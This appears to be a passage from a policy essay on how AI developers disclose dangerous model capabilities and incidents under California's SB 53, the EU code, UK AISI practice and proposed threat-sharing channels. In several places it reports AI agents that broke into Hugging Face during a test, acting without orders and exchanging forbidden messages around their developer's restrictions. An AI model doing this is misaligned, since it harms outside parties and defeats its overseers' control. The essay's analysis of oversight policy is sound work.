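The company's own framework could still lead it to disclose the finding. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and its report on a new model must summarise the steps it took to comply. If the company commits in its framework to testing for hacking assistance, it would probably have to mention those tests in the report. A company that wants to disclose less therefore has a reason to make fewer commitments in its framework.

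The result changes if the model can carry out the whole attack by itself and cause damage on the necessary scale. If the company uses the model internally before release, it must include the risk in the confidential summaries it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It must also publish a summary of the assessment by the day of release. Readers would learn that the model poses a cyber risk and roughly how serious it is. The company could leave out the prompts and attack steps to protect public safety.

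The EU's code covers the original finding as well. It names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. Samwald and colleagues require the Model Report to give the AI Office, among other things:

- all test results relevant to the risk, with the methods, the scoring and comparisons with humans where they exist,
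- at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test,
- any particular transcript that matters for understanding the risk,
- the safeguards and their limitations, and
- a detailed justification for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

Random samples make it harder for a company to show only the transcripts that suit it, and the AI Office can ask for more. EU officials therefore see far more than OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish, but only they read it. The public gets a high-level description that omits details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

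The code lets a developer redact its report to the AI Office only if a national security law requires it. The US government's new process for measuring cyber capabilities is classified, so if officials gave an American company a classified result about its model, the company might have to leave that result out of its report.

A developer also doesn't have to send the AI Office its report until the day the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends a shorter version. Officials in Brussels therefore might not read the evidence about the hospital attack until three weeks after criminals had begun to use the model. American officials can see a model before its release only if the company volunteers it.

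Now suppose a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital in Belgium. Because a human directed the attack, the company would probably have no duty to report it to California. Under the EU's code, it must send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where that applies, within a period that depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
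- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach,
- 10 days for a death, and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the causes, including what the criminal typed and which safeguards failed. Other hospitals do not receive it, so they depend on the authorities to warn them.

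### What Britain publishes

UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", according to the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They still considered it a model because it has recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out, paying them unusually well and hiring them quickly.

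UK AISI publishes scores and general methods but withholds material that an attacker could copy, as it did with Mythos Preview. It can publish more freely about open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which it can test without a developer's cooperation.

British readers therefore learn about some dangers that American officials would now withhold, but they cannot tell what is missing. If UK AISI publishes nothing about a new model, it may not have tested the model, may have found nothing notable, or may have found something too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. A regular list of the models it had tested, without results, would let readers rule out the first possibility with little risk to security. Developers might object if the list revealed models they had not yet announced.

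### Confidential reports and incident reports

Confidential reporting is most useful for models that a company has not released. These models have no public system card yet, but they may already be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company is also likely to be more open with an official than with its customers and rivals. California's lawmakers justified the secrecy by arguing that disclosing some reports to the public could threaten safety or hamper the response to an incident.

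Early drafts of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, limits access to staff who need to know, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Journalists, independent researchers and other developers see none of this information unless an official or the company shares it. Illinois also exempts certain information from its freedom-of-information law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

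Officials learn from incident reports about harm that pre-release tests missed, but how much they learn depends on what counts as an incident. A thief who steals a model's weights and sends them abroad defeats an export control, yet SB 53 requires a report of the theft itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU's code requires companies to report such a theft within five days.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The law also covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that agents exchanging forbidden messages during a hacking test do not meet that description. A regulator could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure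 hacking, not to see whether agents would escape their restrictions.

California must produce its first annual public report on incidents by January 2027, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. Illinois will do the same from 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Keeping the companies anonymous may make these reports very vague, because there are so few companies that almost any specific description of an incident would identify the one responsible. The EU code's drafters expected its strictest duties to cover only 5 to 15 developers.

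### Whistleblowers

All these arrangements depend on companies to report honestly, but whistleblower protection gives officials another source of information. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing an employee who works on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

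Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. An employee who files a report receives monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but it does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Two of the safety employees OpenAI fired say they lost their jobs because of their contacts with evaluators. Even if they are right, SB 53 might not have protected them, although California's general whistleblower law also remains in force. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection before passing the bill, which probably excludes embedded evaluators too.

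In July 2025, the people who led the drafting of Europe's code called whistleblower protection a gap and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports. The code mentions not retaliating against staff only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. A dedicated channel would give officials more information, but the public would still learn of a warning only if officials acted on it or the law let the employee speak openly.

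### A proposed centre for threat information

Governments also know things that developers do not. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a terrorist group is trying to grow a particular pathogen, and a developer may have noticed a customer asking odd questions about it. Neither can recognise the danger alone, and secrecy rules prevent the agency from telling most companies what to look for.

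In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposed an "AI Threat Fusion Center", a permanent body in which government and company staff with security clearances could exchange classified information. Companies would use what they learned to design safeguards and more realistic tests. The government would receive reports of suspicious customers and could look for patterns across companies.

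Hersman would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have organisations for sharing information about them. Biological attacks are rare, so officials have few real cases to learn from and no established channel to AI developers. She cites a 2025 study in which models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but accepts that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

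She considers the June 2026 order to Anthropic an example of what happens without such a body, because officials and the company had no shared facts and had to improvise the rules. She seems partly right. Staff who already knew each other could have checked the Amazon researchers' method against other models within hours. But shared facts would not have settled how much risk to accept, and after the order developers may hesitate to report a weakness to such a centre.

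The centre would leave most people uninformed by design. It would probably exclude small developers without cleared staff, many foreign researchers at the large companies, and academic scientists who might spot an error in the analysis. Customers would not know when a company had passed their conversations to the government, which is one reason Hersman asks for strong protections for civil liberties.

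### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting without orders from anyone at OpenAI. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen a skilled attack from American computers and might well have blamed the American government. A prompt explanation could have discouraged them from retaliating.

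The explanation would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, and evidence strong enough to show which it was might expose how that government's systems work. Each side would be reluctant to report an incident that revealed a weakness in its best models or an ability the other side did not know about.

Messages between the two governments would not reach the companies and citizens affected, or other countries, even those where the same model was running. The US government can also share only what it knows. If a developer took the full 15 days that California allows for reporting an incident, US officials might have nothing to tell the Chinese government until long after Chinese investigators had reached their own conclusions.
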